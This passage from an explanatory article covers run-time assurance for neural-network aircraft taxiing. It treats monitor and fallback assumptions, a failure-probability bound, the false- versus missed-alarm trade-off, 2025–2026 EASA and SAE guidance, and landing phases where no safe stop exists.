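- **The monitor is sound.** Its true position error never exceeds the ε used in the margin. A dirty lens could mislead the network and the computer-vision monitor together if they share a camera.
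- **The physical model is valid.** With the margin set at 2.5 m for a dry runway, the aircraft on the slippery runway in the table would end up 2 m over the edge.
- **The fallback is always available.** The brakes have to work at the moment the monitor calls for them.

Cofer's team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that the software meets them. They also used a tool to check contracts between components, which state what outputs each component must produce when its inputs meet certain assumptions. These methods can rule out mistakes in the switching logic, but they can't show that a GPS receiver is accurate or that the runway is dry.

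If the logic is correct, the chance of leaving the runway is at most the sum of three probabilities:

P(monitor unsound) + P(physical model wrong) + P(fallback unavailable).

The limit doesn't depend on the network's error rate. With invented values of 1 in 100,000 taxi runs for the monitor and 1 in a million for each of the others, the limit is 1.2 in 100,000, even if the network is wrong on every run. The aircraft should do better than this if the network is usually right, because it then seldom needs the monitor.

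This independence also makes the network easier to replace. Cofer's design follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The standard's developers want the FAA to let manufacturers improve such a function without recertifying the whole aircraft. A language-model router, by contrast, needs new scores whenever a model changes.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, since GPS and basic line detection are enough to tell whether the aircraft is near the edge. A monitor that had to recognise a person on the runway might need its own neural network, which engineers would also have to verify.

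### False and missed alarms

A missed alarm can put the aircraft on the grass. A false alarm stops it, which delays other traffic and may be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land. Suppose that one taxi run in 10,000 includes a dangerous steering error, and that leaving the runway is 1,000 times as bad as a stop. The table compares two settings of an imaginary monitor over 10,000 runs. The cautious setting catches 99% of dangerous errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal runs. The lenient setting catches 90% and raises a false alarm on 0.1%.

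| Setting | Unnecessary stops | Average number of runway exits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cautious | 100 | 0.01 | 111 |
| Lenient | 10 | 0.1 | 111 |

The two settings have the same average penalty, but the aircraft leaves the runway ten times as often with the lenient one. A regulator who limits runway exits may accept only the cautious setting, even though about 99% of its alarms are false. People tend to stop responding to an alarm that is nearly always false, which weakens any system that relies on a pilot to act.

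The Simplex rule leaves less room for this trade because it allows no missed alarms while its assumptions hold. All the monitor's uncertainty therefore leads to false alarms. Suppose the wheels are 5 m from the edge when the aircraft is on the centreline. With a drift of 1 m/s and a position error of 0.5 m, the monitor intervenes once the aircraft is 2 m off the centreline. If the position error is 2 m, it intervenes at 0.5 m, well within the 1.5 m that Boeing allowed TaxiNet. The designer can't relax the threshold to reduce these needless stops, but can use a more accurate position estimate, faster detection, better brakes or a lower taxi speed.

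### Aviation guidance in 2025 and 2026

Regulators are still deciding what to require of learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages, with three months for comments. In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

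Existing guidance calls for some monitoring. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) lists mandatory supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that these conditions match the training data. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which they intend the system. This brings back the problem of listing every condition, and developers must also prove that the list has no critical gaps.

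For systems already in service, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. However, EASA's paper sets no limit on how many failures a monitor may miss.

The industry guidelines for machine learning in aircraft systems are late. In August 2025 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish them in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed run-time assurance and recommended more research on real-time monitoring.

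### When there is no safe stop

Braking works as a fallback for a slow taxi, but not immediately after touchdown. At 60 m/s, with the same braking rate, an aircraft needs 24 seconds and 720 m to stop. A sideways drift that starts at 1 m/s and falls steadily to zero as the aircraft slows would carry it 12 m, so it still needs steering while it brakes.

Paul and colleagues study a hypothetical system that lines up an aircraft with the runway during landing. They rate both a loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so switching off the network is no safer than letting it make a mistake. False alarms are also dangerous, because an input filter that rejects too many images can cause a loss of steering.

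The design by Paul and colleagues has three cameras, each with its own network, and raises an alarm if all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. This may catch a fault in one camera or network, depending on how the flight computer combines the outputs. But if the three networks were trained on the same data, they may all make the same mistake, which would not trigger the alarm. The alarm also helps only if a pilot or another system can take over the steering. Paul and colleagues present the three networks as a simple example, and list reliable detection of failures during operation among the open questions.

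An aircraft in flight can't stop, so Cofer's fallback in a later project on avoiding collisions was a conventional avoidance function. The safety goal depended on assumptions about how other aircraft behave. The team later flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance, in work from 2022 that *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites.

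The taxiing guarantee depends on having a safe state and enough warning to reach it. Many prediction tasks have neither. If EDF produced no demand forecast, the power stations would still need a schedule. A phone that doesn't classify a fall may leave its owner without an ambulance. An investor has something like a safe state in government bills, but prices can jump overnight past any level at which the investor planned to sell. An aircraft has to cross the last 2.5 m of runway before leaving it, which gives the monitor time to act.
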